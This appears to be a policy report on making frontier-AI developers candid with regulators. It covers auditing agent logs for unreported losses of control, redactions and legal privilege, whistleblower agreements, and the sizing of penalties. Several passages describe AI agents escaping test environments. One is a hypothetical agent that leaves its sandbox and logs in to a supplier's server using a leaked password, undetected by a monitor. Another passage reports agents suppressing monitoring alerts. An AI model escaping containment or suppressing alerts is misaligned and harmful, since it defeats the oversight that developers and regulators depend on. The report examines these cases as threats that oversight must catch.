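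Six out of 200 is 3%, which suggests about 60 losses of control among the 2,000 alerts, three times the 20 the developer reported. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28 to 128, but even the low end is above 20. The four missing incidents are stronger evidence than the estimate, because the regulator can ask the developer about each one. The developer may have good answers, such as that two of the alerts came from the same escape or that its staff read the definition differently.

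The regulator has to start with the logs. If it had started with the 20 incidents the developer reported and looked them up in the logs, it could have found all 20 and learned nothing about the ones the developer left out.

Random sampling is much more likely to catch repeated omissions than a single serious one. If 40 of the 2,000 alerts were unreported losses of control, a sample of 200 would have a better than 98% chance of including at least one. If there were only one, the chance would be 10%. The regulator should therefore also read every alert that the developer's software ranked most severe.

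### What the check can miss

The sample contains only runs that raised an alert, so it would omit any escape that the monitoring software didn't detect or whose alert an agent had suppressed. OpenAI said in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts. To find such escapes, the regulator needs records that the developer and its agents don't control, such as complaints from hacked companies or a cloud provider's network records.

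A developer could also remove awkward runs before handing over the list. To guard against this, the regulator could require the developer to send a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone edits them. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the logs contain. It lets the regulator detect later deletions, but it can't show that the logs were complete to begin with.

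Reviewing even a sample of 200 requires people who can tell an escape from a harmless software error, and AI companies compete to hire them. A regulator could use an AI model to sort the logs first, though relying on one made by the company under review would be unwise.

Logs also record what a model did without necessarily showing why it did it.

Privacy is easier to protect if regulators routinely see only the logs from internal testing and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Agents working inside the company may still handle customers' data, so the developer would have to mask names and passwords. The regulator could then ask to see the unmasked version of any passage that mattered to an incident.

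## What may a developer lawfully keep from the regulator?

A developer usually can't withhold a document from its regulator just because it contains a trade secret. Trade secret rules and most rules that protect sensitive security information mostly limit what the public sees. But a developer can refuse a regulator's demand for material covered by legal privilege, the right to keep confidential communications with lawyers from courts and regulators.

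A company may answer only that something is "confidential." A regulator that doesn't ask which legal protection the company is claiming could give up information it has a right to see.

### Redactions

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer's training methods probably qualify. An embarrassing test result is less likely to qualify, because publishing it would hurt the developer's reputation more than it would help a rival build a better model.

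*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lets a developer redact documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois Act contain the same rule.

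The redaction rule applies when a developer "publishes" a document. Martinez (2025) infers that a developer can't redact what it sends only to the state, such as its summaries of risk from internal use. That seems right, but the developer writes those summaries and can leave its secrets out, which limits how much this helps the state.

None of the three laws expressly gives the state access to the unredacted text that developers must keep. New York's original RAISE Act would have required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law dropped this duty, although it lets New York's new AI office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

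Illinois law gives independent auditors access to unredacted material, but a developer can make them read it on its premises and forbid notes or copies. State officials can't get the full audit report even if they ask. Yet the same law exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests. The main remaining reason to redact the state's copy is therefore the fear that somebody will leak or steal it.

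### Public-records requests

In the United States, anyone can ask a government agency for its records. Without an exemption, a competitor could obtain a report that a developer had sent in confidence. All three states exempt critical safety incident reports and summaries of internal risk from these requests. California must also restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know." The public will get annual reports with anonymized totals, and California's first is due from January 2027.

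These exemptions cover named kinds of report, so they may not cover everything a developer would have to submit under a candor condition. If New York's office used its rulemaking power to require raw logs, the developer would probably have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets, which might not protect a fact that is merely embarrassing. A candor condition should therefore have its own exemption for confidential submissions. Outsiders couldn't check those submissions, though, just as they can't check the internal-risk summaries.

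### Secrets that belong to somebody else

A developer's files also contain secrets that belong to data suppliers and outside testers. Nondisclosure agreements with these companies usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but Martinez points out that some disclosures under SB 53 are optional and may not be covered. Correcting an incident report, which SB 53 allows but doesn't require, seems to be one of them. A developer could therefore breach a contract by correcting an honest mistake. Making corrections mandatory would largely remove that risk.

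SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government. A developer that tests a model for the military under terms that forbid disclosure could therefore lawfully leave the results out of its reports to California. The exception depends on the contract's wording, so the developer and the federal agency could agree to more secrecy than the work needs.

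### The EU's confidentiality article

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how, under the EU's Act, the public gets a summary of a model's training content, while sensitive details go to narrower audiences in confidence.

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and other authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it.

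Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favors companies, because the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and merely asserting confidentiality is often enough to obstruct access. The criticism was published about a year before the AI Office's first formal requests, so for frontier AI it is a prediction. Article 78 also doesn't expressly allow a company to refuse a necessary request because the answer is secret. A developer has a better argument if the request is too broad. An official will find it harder to show strict necessity for every log from the past year than for the logs of a particular escape.

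The deletion duty could hinder supervision in a less obvious way, because supervisors need old filings to compare with new ones. The AI Office would have to argue that ongoing supervision is a reason to keep them.

### What if the regulator gets hacked?

Developers have good reason to doubt that governments can keep their secrets. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, discovered that hackers had been reading its email. They had access to more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 messages from May 2023 onward, according to Banking Dive. JPMorgan Chase, BNY and Bank of America reportedly stopped sending the agency information electronically.

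In March 2026 hackers stole about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account, and another group published it online. CERT-EU's *European Commission cloud breach* (2026) says that the account supported public websites and that the Commission found its internal systems unaffected. The breach is therefore weak evidence about how safe the AI Office's files are.

The banks objected to how they were sending information, not to their regulator's right to see it. S&P Global mentions paper and flash drives as less efficient alternatives. These would be poor ways to deliver 400 gigabytes of agent logs, but officials could read the logs at the developer's office, much as Illinois allows for auditors. The officials would need to take away their own notes and a digital fingerprint of the files.

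A regulator should also avoid collecting what it doesn't need. It can test a model without holding a copy of the weights, and it can learn that a model produced a working cyberattack without storing the attack code. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tell regulators first about the origins of internal models and publish the information after a short delay. They concede that no such arrangement can stop a regulator from finding a developer's practices worrying, but that isn't a legitimate reason for keeping them confidential.

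### What legal privilege protects

The leading American case on privilege in company investigations began in January 1976, when accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug company Upjohn had made payments, suspected to be bribes, to government officials. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to its foreign managers, and lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other employees. The company then voluntarily sent the SEC a report on some of the payments and gave the tax authorities a copy. The tax authorities demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, and Upjohn refused.

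In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what junior employees tell a company's lawyers, because lawyers often need that information to give sound advice. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who could act on the advice, worrying that wider protection would encourage executives to ignore unpleasant facts and create a "zone of silence." The Supreme Court also held that a tax summons doesn't override the separate protection for work lawyers do to prepare for litigation, since Congress had shown no intention of removing it. A candor condition that simply demanded "all information" would probably leave both protections in place too.

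But the Court protected communications, not the facts in them. Upjohn couldn't hide a payment by describing it to a lawyer. The tax authorities had a list of everyone the lawyers had interviewed and could question those people themselves.

That alternative works less well for an AI incident. A manager can say whether he paid an official, but finding out why an agent escaped may take weeks of work on huge logs. If lawyers direct that work, the regulator may get the logs but have to repeat the analysis. A company can choose to release such an analysis, as Cruise did with the Quinn Emanuel review, but it can also withhold it.

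### Sorting an incident memo

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an internal test and logs in to a supplier's server. The company's lawyer asks two engineers to explain what happened, so that the lawyer can advise the company on its legal position. A candor condition requires the company to volunteer material facts and answer questions completely, but doesn't remove legal privilege. The company could sort the memo like this:

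| Line in the memo | What the regulator must get | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| "You asked us to explain Monday's escape so you can advise the company." | At most, the memo's existence, date and authors | The request |
| "At 2:10 a.m. the agent left the test environment and logged in to a supplier's server." | The fact, in a separate report | The sentence to the lawyer |
| "It used a password that our script had left in a shared folder." | The fact | The sentence and the password itself |
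| "We attach the logs." | The logs, which existed before the lawyer asked for a memo | Nothing, apart from masked personal data |
| "A colleague reported the exposed password in January." | The original staff ticket and the fact of the warning | The sentence to the lawyer |
| "We think the monitor missed the escape because it doesn't check shared folders." | The known facts about the monitor, and a truthful answer if asked about the cause | The engineers' reasoning as they gave it to the lawyer |
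| "Two other teams use the same folder, and nobody has checked their agents." | The fact, without delay | The sentence to the lawyer |
| "Our fix uses an unreleased training method." | Enough detail to judge the fix, in confidence | The details from the public, but not from the regulator |
| "Do we have to report this as a loss of control?" | Nothing | The question and the lawyer's answer |

The company can keep the memo and still comply, provided it writes a complete factual report and hands over the logs and the ticket.

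The line about the monitor is the hardest to sort because it mixes a fact about the software with a theory about the cause. Privilege lets the company withhold the engineers' discussion of that theory with their lawyer, but it doesn't permit a false answer. If the regulator asks what went wrong, the company can't say it has no idea when its engineers have a well-supported explanation.

A court might also decide that the memo isn't privileged. If the company's engineers write the same analysis after every serious incident, copying a lawyer on it doesn't turn it into a request for legal advice. A regulator can use this by requiring a root-cause analysis of every serious incident, as California's DMV required from Cruise. The engineers would then have to write one for the regulator, whether or not the lawyer also wanted one.

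The company can't withhold the January ticket by claiming that it is incriminating. The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, but companies in the United States don't have that right. An engineer who fears prosecution can still refuse to answer questions, which makes the company's records more important.

### Showing the memo to one agency

The company might want to show the regulator the whole memo, perhaps to prove that it took the escape seriously. That could hurt the company in court, because people suing over the escape might then get the memo too.

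Marc Toberoff was representing the heirs of Superman's creators in a dispute with D.C. Comics when federal prosecutors subpoenaed privileged documents from him. They promised not to give the documents to private parties unless a law or court order required it, and Toberoff handed them over without redactions. D.C. Comics immediately asked for them, and the Ninth Circuit decided that he had waived the privilege (Holland & Knight, 2012).

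Toberoff had relied on selective waiver, the doctrine that a company can show privileged documents to the government and still withhold them from everyone else. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012) lists nine other federal appeals courts that had rejected it. Only the Eighth Circuit had accepted it, reasoning that rejecting it might discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate them (vLex's *Ninth Circuit Rejects 'Selective Waiver' Of Attorney-Client Privilege In Government Investigations*).

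A developer could argue that it didn't waive privilege voluntarily because its license required it to hand over the memo. This argument might fail, based on a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had given privileged material to a Defense Department auditor. The First Circuit treated the disclosure as voluntary because MIT had chosen to become a defense contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. A court could say that a developer likewise chose to apply for a license, though the developer would have a somewhat better case than MIT if it couldn't legally operate without one.

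### The banking exception

Under a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged information to a listed regulator during supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. A companion provision lets federal agencies share the material without waiving the privilege. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that banks therefore don't have to choose between obeying their regulators and protecting their legal advice.

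The statute's list of regulators matters. An older version omitted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had to argue that Congress meant to give it the same authority as other bank supervisors (Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*). Congress later added the bureau to the list.

The statute covers what happens after a bank discloses privileged material, so whether the bank must disclose it is open to argument. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do with It* says that bank regulators can fully interview a bank's in-house lawyers and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view. The OCC's own rules exempt privileged documents from discovery in enforcement cases, though these differ from routine examinations.

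### A similar clause for AI

A clause for AI could let a developer keep its privilege against everyone else when it gives privileged material to the AI regulator, another agency named in the law, or an auditor the law requires it to hire. The clause needs to name auditors specifically because they would do much of the detailed checking under both the Illinois Act and H.R. 9925, and a clause that covered only government agencies might expose whatever the auditors saw.

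The best argument for the clause is that the present rule gives private plaintiffs very little. A well-advised developer won't show the memo to the regulator if doing so could expose it in court, so neither the regulator nor the plaintiffs see it. With the clause, at least the regulator could read it. Plaintiffs could still obtain the logs and question the engineers, because the clause wouldn't make any facts secret.

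Courts that reject selective waiver reason that the privilege exists to encourage people to speak frankly to their lawyers, not to help them cooperate with the government. According to Willamette Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit also thought that Congress hadn't been willing to create a selective waiver privilege. A company could abuse selective waiver, too, by showing officials a flattering investigation and withholding a damning one. The clause should therefore let the regulator demand related privileged documents once a developer chooses to rely on some.

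Making developers hand over every privileged memo would be riskier. The bank statute preserves the privilege against outsiders but not against the agency that receives the material, so developers would have to assume the regulator might use their lawyers' advice against them. Lawyers would put less in writing, and engineers might tell them less. A better rule would make disclosure of privileged memos optional but require a separate factual analysis of each serious incident. The regulator would lose access to some candid legal discussion, but it rarely needs that to decide whether a model is safe.

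States could adopt part of this themselves, but a state clause might not hold up in federal court, and only Congress can reliably fix that. Federal judges generally apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so a developer that relied on California's clause could still have to give the memo to someone suing it under a federal statute.

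## Can employment agreements stop staff from talking to regulators?

A regulator that can't get a privileged memo can still ask employees for the facts in it. But many companies have staff sign agreements that seem to forbid answering. American courts probably wouldn't enforce such an agreement against someone who reported lawbreaking to the government, but it can still keep people quiet. Some regulators therefore punish companies just for writing these agreements.

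### Why a candor duty depends on staff

When a company omits a fact from a report, often only its own staff can reveal it. Any of the more than 100 people on Cruise's crisis call could have told California's DMV about the dragging that day.

Insiders can also save a regulator a lot of work. SEC officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that insiders can direct them to useful documents or explain how a company's practices work (*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026). Similarly, an engineer could tell an AI regulator which of a million agent runs to examine first.

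Suppose 100 employees know about a hidden test result, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 63%. If an agreement cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%. Employees influence one another, so the real numbers would differ, but an agreement that deters most people can keep a fact hidden even when many of them know it.

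### How an agreement keeps people quiet

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars employees from revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause bars them from criticizing the company. The company can withhold severance pay or shares from employees who don't sign. It can also require staff to get permission before speaking to officials, or to tell the company after they do.

Specialists told GAO that courts probably won't enforce very broad NDAs, but that employees may not know this. Legal advice costs money, and so does a court case, even if the employee wins. If an engineer has $2 million in shares and a 10% chance of losing them if she reports, reporting costs her $200,000 more on average than keeping quiet, before legal fees.

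A duty to notify the company also harms investigations. Federal Trade Commission officials told GAO that some people bound by NDAs had refused to cooperate, while others cooperated only after warning the company under investigation. The warning gave the company time to prepare its answers and shape testimony.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all the equity they had already earned. Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to decide.

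Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company released most former employees from the clauses and promised not to cancel any vested equity.

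That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" about AI risks. They complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they cover illegal conduct and many of the dangers they feared were still legal. William Saunders, who signed the letter, later told a Senate committee that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions on its own (Saunders (2024)).

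The agreement Piper described was mainly a threat to public criticism. Anonymous whistleblowers made allegations that are more serious for a candor duty in a complaint to the SEC and a follow-up letter dated July 1, 2024. They said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2024)). Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week that the agreements also allegedly required staff to tell OpenAI about their contacts with regulators.

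Senator Chuck Grassley then asked Sam Altman for the revised agreements. He also asked for a record of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI says it has since fixed its agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced a case over the agreements, so the whistleblowers' claims remain allegations.

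### Protecting a person or forbidding the clause

Most whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, such as firing or demoting somebody who has reported. An employee who is punished may spend years proving why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

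A law can also make the clause unenforceable. That gives the employee a defense if the company sues, but the company loses nothing by leaving the clause in the contract and hoping it still deters staff from talking to regulators.

A ban on the agreement itself makes it a violation for a company to ask anyone to sign. The regulator can enforce the ban by reading contracts, without showing that an agreement silenced an employee or that anyone had a secret they wanted to report.

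SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids any person to "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). According to Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?*, a company can violate the rule without intending to impede anyone.

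In 2015, in the first case about such an agreement, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement. It did so even though KBR had written the statement before the law behind the rule existed and had agreed to fix it. KBR also had to try to contact employees who had signed the statement and tell them they didn't need the company's permission to speak to the government. OpenAI's later corrections therefore wouldn't necessarily protect it from sanctions.

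The largest penalty in GAO's figures was $18 million, which J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay in January 2024. From 2020 to 2023, the firm regularly asked clients to sign confidentiality agreements when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative, which is almost as bad as complete silence for a regulator that doesn't yet know there is a problem.

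The SEC brought 11 cases over attempts to impede whistleblowers in the 2024 fiscal year, its highest annual total. Companies evidently still write these clauses, although the number of cases also depends on how hard the SEC looks for them. The main weakness of the SEC's rule for AI is that it covers only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, so it doesn't help an engineer who wants to report a dangerous test result to an AI regulator.

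### The NRC's version

The NRC attaches the same kind of ban to its licenses. Under paragraph (f) of section 50.7, no employment agreement may "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from taking a concern to the NRC or the employer. The ban also applies to agreements that settle an employee's complaint, and it covers concerns about potential violations and "other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities." Under paragraph (c), the NRC can suspend or revoke the license if the license holder, an applicant or one of their contractors commits a breach (Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011)). A parallel NRC rule still contained the same ban in July 2026.

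The word "discourage" makes paragraph (f) stricter than the ban on retaliation in the same section, because a clause can violate it just by discouraging staff from raising concerns. In a case against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, NRC staff argued that a manager's complaint and TVA's investigation of it were retaliation because they could have dissuaded a reasonable worker from raising concerns. According to Pillsbury, an NRC board rejected this argument because retaliation requires an action that changes someone's pay or conditions of employment.

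### Who is covered in AI?

The rules that apply to AI developers differ in whom they protect, what those people may report and whether the clause itself is illegal:

| Law | Who is protected? | What may they report? | Is the clause itself forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general labor law | Employees, but not contractors | Violations of law; for certain safety staff, catastrophic dangers too | Yes, if it prevents a protected report |
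| New York's general labor law | Employees and contractors | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Not expressly |
| Illinois's general whistleblower law | Employees | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers | Employers can't have policies that prevent reports of violations to the government |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | It can't waive the protection, and countries must penalize attempts to hinder reports |
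| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Employees | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers | No, but it can't be enforced against a whistleblower |

California's law, SB 53, has the most complicated coverage. Any employee can report a violation of it, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But if a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report it, and only if the danger meets the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition could include much of a developer's staff or only a small safety team, and courts may have to decide which.

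SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, even though developers often use them to attack models and evaluate their safety. Early drafts of the bill included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press. The penalty for violating the whistleblower rules is $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for the law's other violations. Employees who suffer retaliation can also sue, but the law's ambiguous remedies will probably make litigation long and expensive, according to Tech Policy Press.

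SB 53 gives employees another way to raise concerns. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell the board about reports every quarter. This can help fix a problem early, but it doesn't inform the state.

The Hugging Face attack shows the most important gap in protection. The attack was not close to catastrophic, and in California's view it was not reportable under SB 53. If an OpenAI engineer had told the state about it before the company did, the engineer would have needed to point to some other violation, perhaps of OpenAI's own framework, to be sure of protection. New York's law would have been more useful, since it covers serious dangers to even one person.

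The EU extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026. The directive also protects people who are not employees, including whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Its effect will depend partly on national courts and on the penalties each member state sets.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, partly in response to OpenAI's exit agreements. By default, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The bill would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law. An employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and after 180 days could take the case to a jury in federal court (National Whistleblower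 Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time covering contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, writing on August 20 while both proposals were still pending, support the legislation but think it helps only after somebody has spoken. They would add a ban, modeled on Rule 21F-17, on agreements that stop staff from talking to regulators, and a sentence explicitly defining the removal of an employee's equity as retaliation. They would also protect unpaid outside testers, whose access a developer can cut off if they find something inconvenient.

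### What about the company's secrets?

Developers need confidentiality agreements. An employee who leaves for a competitor may know how the company trains its models, and one with broad access might be able to copy the weights. OnLabor treats protecting trade secrets while allowing useful disclosures as one of the main difficulties in writing whistleblower laws.

The usual solution is a carve-out, a sentence that excludes communications with the government from the agreement. The company can still sue an employee who gives a training method to a competitor or a newspaper. In light of the J.P. Morgan case, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler also advised firms to exclude reports to government authorities expressly. When employees settle retaliation complaints through the federal workplace safety agency, nothing in the settlement limits their right to give the government information under the agency's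 template. The agency won't close a case if the settlement restricts that right.

A workable carve-out for AI staff might read: "Nothing in this or any other agreement stops you from giving the AI regulator information, including confidential information. You don't need our permission, and you don't have to tell us." Without the second sentence, an agreement could allow staff to report but require them to tell the company.

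The carve-out can have limits. Rule 21F-17 makes an exception for certain confidentiality agreements about a client's legal representation, and an AI rule could do the same for privileged memos. The regulator could also tell staff never to send model weights, since an engineer doesn't need them to prove that a test happened.

### What a license condition could add

A candor condition would widen the protection employees already have. If a developer must volunteer material safety facts, hiding one becomes a violation, so any California employee who reports the concealment is reporting lawbreaking. The engineer in the Hugging Face example would no longer have to show that the danger was catastrophic.

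The license could also forbid any term that discourages reports to the regulator, as the NRC does, and apply this rule to contractor agreements, severance deals and share plans. The developer would certify every year that all its agreements contain an exception for such reports. A false certificate would breach the candor duty, even if the developer never enforced a restrictive clause.

But somebody has to check the certificates. A 2012 law requires federal agencies to include a statement of whistleblower rights in their own NDAs (Department of Education Office of Inspector General, *U.S. Department of Education’s Nondisclosure Policies, Forms, and Agreements*, 2025). When an inspector general examined five NDAs at the National Security Agency, four didn't mention whistleblower protections and the fifth lacked the current wording (Government Executive, 2026). Five other agreements that implied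 a duty of secrecy but weren't labeled as NDAs also lacked the wording, so an honest official who checked only the labeled NDAs would have missed half of the deficient agreements.

The regulator should collect every employment agreement template and compare it with a sample of signed agreements. OpenAI's whistleblowers similarly urged the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA. Former staff also need to hear about any correction to these agreements, because they may still believe an old one binds them. For current staff, the NRC requires license holders to post a notice about employees' rights where workers will see it on their way in or out.

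Besides contracts, a company can use its control over share sales to put pressure on staff. Sayidali and colleagues note that employees of private AI companies often can't sell their shares except in sales the company organizes. A developer whose agreements don't restrict talking to regulators could still leave a troublesome former employee out of the next sale. The license could require the developer to keep a written reason for each exclusion, so the regulator would at least have a record to examine.

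## How large should penalties be, and should they reach individuals?

A candor condition deters concealment only if the developer expects to lose more by concealing information than by disclosing it. The fines in today's state AI laws are often too small to ensure this, while suspending the license may be so drastic that the regulator never does it. Both penalties fall on the company, although individuals decide what to leave out of a report. Regulators and prosecutors have therefore pursued some of those individuals personally, with mixed results.

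### When does silence pay?

Hiding a fact is profitable when the gain from silence is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so if the state has a 50% chance of discovering an omission, the expected penalty is at most $500,000. A model that earns $10 million a day brings in that much in 72 minutes.

This assumes the company keeps its gain even if the state catches it, as it usually would with revenue from an early launch. If a court also took the gain away, silence would be profitable only for gains above $1 million, because half the time the company would lose the gain and pay the fine. Taking the gain away therefore doubles the deterrent in this example without raising the fine.

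The break-even point moves much further with a daily fine or a suspension. The table uses invented figures for both, with a suspension that costs the developer $10 million a day:

| Penalty | Total cost | Silence pays above this gain if the chance of discovery is 10% | And if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $1 million a day for 100 days of silence | $100 million | $10 million | $50 million |
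| 30-day suspension | $300 million | $30 million | $150 million |

Daily fines can discourage a developer from confessing. Suppose a developer has hidden a test result for 100 days and the fine is $1 million a day. If it confesses now, it owes $100 million. If it stays quiet for another 20 days and the regulator then has a 50% chance of finding out, its expected fine is $60 million. The regulator would have to discount the fine by more than 40% to make confessing cheaper.

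### Why suspension deters more, if anyone believes in it

A suspension costs more than a fine mainly because it grows with the business. A developer that doubles its sales also doubles what it loses each day, and the legislature doesn't have to update a cap. Customers may also switch to a competitor and never come back. (If they merely postpone their purchases, the suspension costs less than the daily sales figure suggests.)

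But if the developer's customers would lose $50 million a day without the model, a 30-day suspension would cost them $1.5 billion, five times what it would cost the developer. If the developer thinks the regulator would impose it only one time in 20, the break-even gain at a 50% chance of discovery falls from $150 million to $7.5 million.

A milder penalty can then deter more. Suppose the regulator could bar the developer from signing up new customers for 30 days, which would cost it $1 million a day, and would do so nine times out of ten. The break-even gain would be $13.5 million, nearly twice as high as with the full suspension. Under an approval regime, the regulator could also stop work on the developer's next application until it received a full account. Existing users would keep their current model, but the developer would fall behind its rivals, which it probably fears more than a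 fine.

### Suspending a license fairly

If a mistaken suspension costs a company $10 million a day, an independent review after five days instead of 30 reduces the loss from $300 million to $50 million.

Britain has written a fairly careful procedure for suspending the authorization of self-driving cars, though it wasn't in force at the end of May 2026. Under a schedule to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must normally tell a company that it intends to suspend an authorization, explain why and consider the company's reply. If the matter is too urgent for that, the government can suspend first, but it must give its reasons at once and then, as soon as reasonably practicable, consider the company's reply and decide whether to lift the suspension.

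The company can appeal to a tribunal on the grounds that the breach never happened, the decision was unreasonable or the government got the procedure wrong. Nothing in the schedule pauses the suspension during an appeal, so a quick first review is important. "As soon as reasonably practicable" is a weak deadline, and an AI law could set a number of days instead.

The government may also suspend an authorization while it investigates a suspicion, but it can't continue the suspension after the inquiry except for as long as it needs to take further action. One ground for suspension is that a requirement "is not or has not been met," and requirements can include sharing information. A company that withheld a report and later supplied it could therefore still face suspension for the original breach.

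A regulator that suspends a license for lack of candor should also state what would end the suspension. California gave Cruise a list of demands, so the company at least knew what it had to produce.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, had itself failed to report a safety defect to NHTSA on time, and it paid far more than Cruise did. An ignition switch in several GM models could slip out of the "run" position and disable the front airbags. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, GM staff, including some supervisors and lawyers, knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could stop airbags from deploying. Federal rules gave GM five days to report a safety defect, but it took about 20 months. By the time of the settlement, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths.

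In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million. Prosecutors charged it with concealing material facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud, but deferred prosecution for three years under an agreement that included an independent monitor. The forfeiture works out to about $1.5 million for each day GM withheld those facts, although part of it was for misleading consumers.

Whether that was enough to deter GM depends on the chance of discovery. If each repair cost $100 (an invented figure), GM's first recall, of about 700,000 cars, would have cost $70 million. GM would have had to carry out the recall anyway if NHTSA had found out, so silence would have made financial sense only if the chance of discovery was below about 7%.

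It isn't clear that anyone at GM reasoned this way. The Justice Department blames the delay on staff who wanted time to "fully package, present, explain and handle" the problem and who kept their inquiry outside the normal recall process. They seem to have been managing how the bad news would look. A larger corporate fine might not have changed their minds, particularly since GM's shareholders would have paid it.

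### What a company's penalty leaves out

Suppose an executive will get a $2 million bonus if a model launches on time, but an honest report would delay the launch. A $1 million fine would fall on the company, so the executive may expect to lose nothing personally by hiding the truth. If discovery also meant a five-year ban from jobs that pay $1 million a year, a 50% chance of discovery would cost the executive $2.5 million on average, more than the bonus.

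Governments can prosecute individuals for ordinary crimes, such as lying to an agency or obstructing its investigation. They can also create offenses for a particular industry that hold a named manager responsible for the company's information. Or they can control who may hold a senior job, as British financial regulators do.

### Joe Sullivan and Uber's second breach

The ride-hailing company Uber suffered a data breach in 2014, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating its security. Joe Sullivan joined as chief security officer the next year. He gave the FTC a presentation and testified about how Uber encrypted its data.

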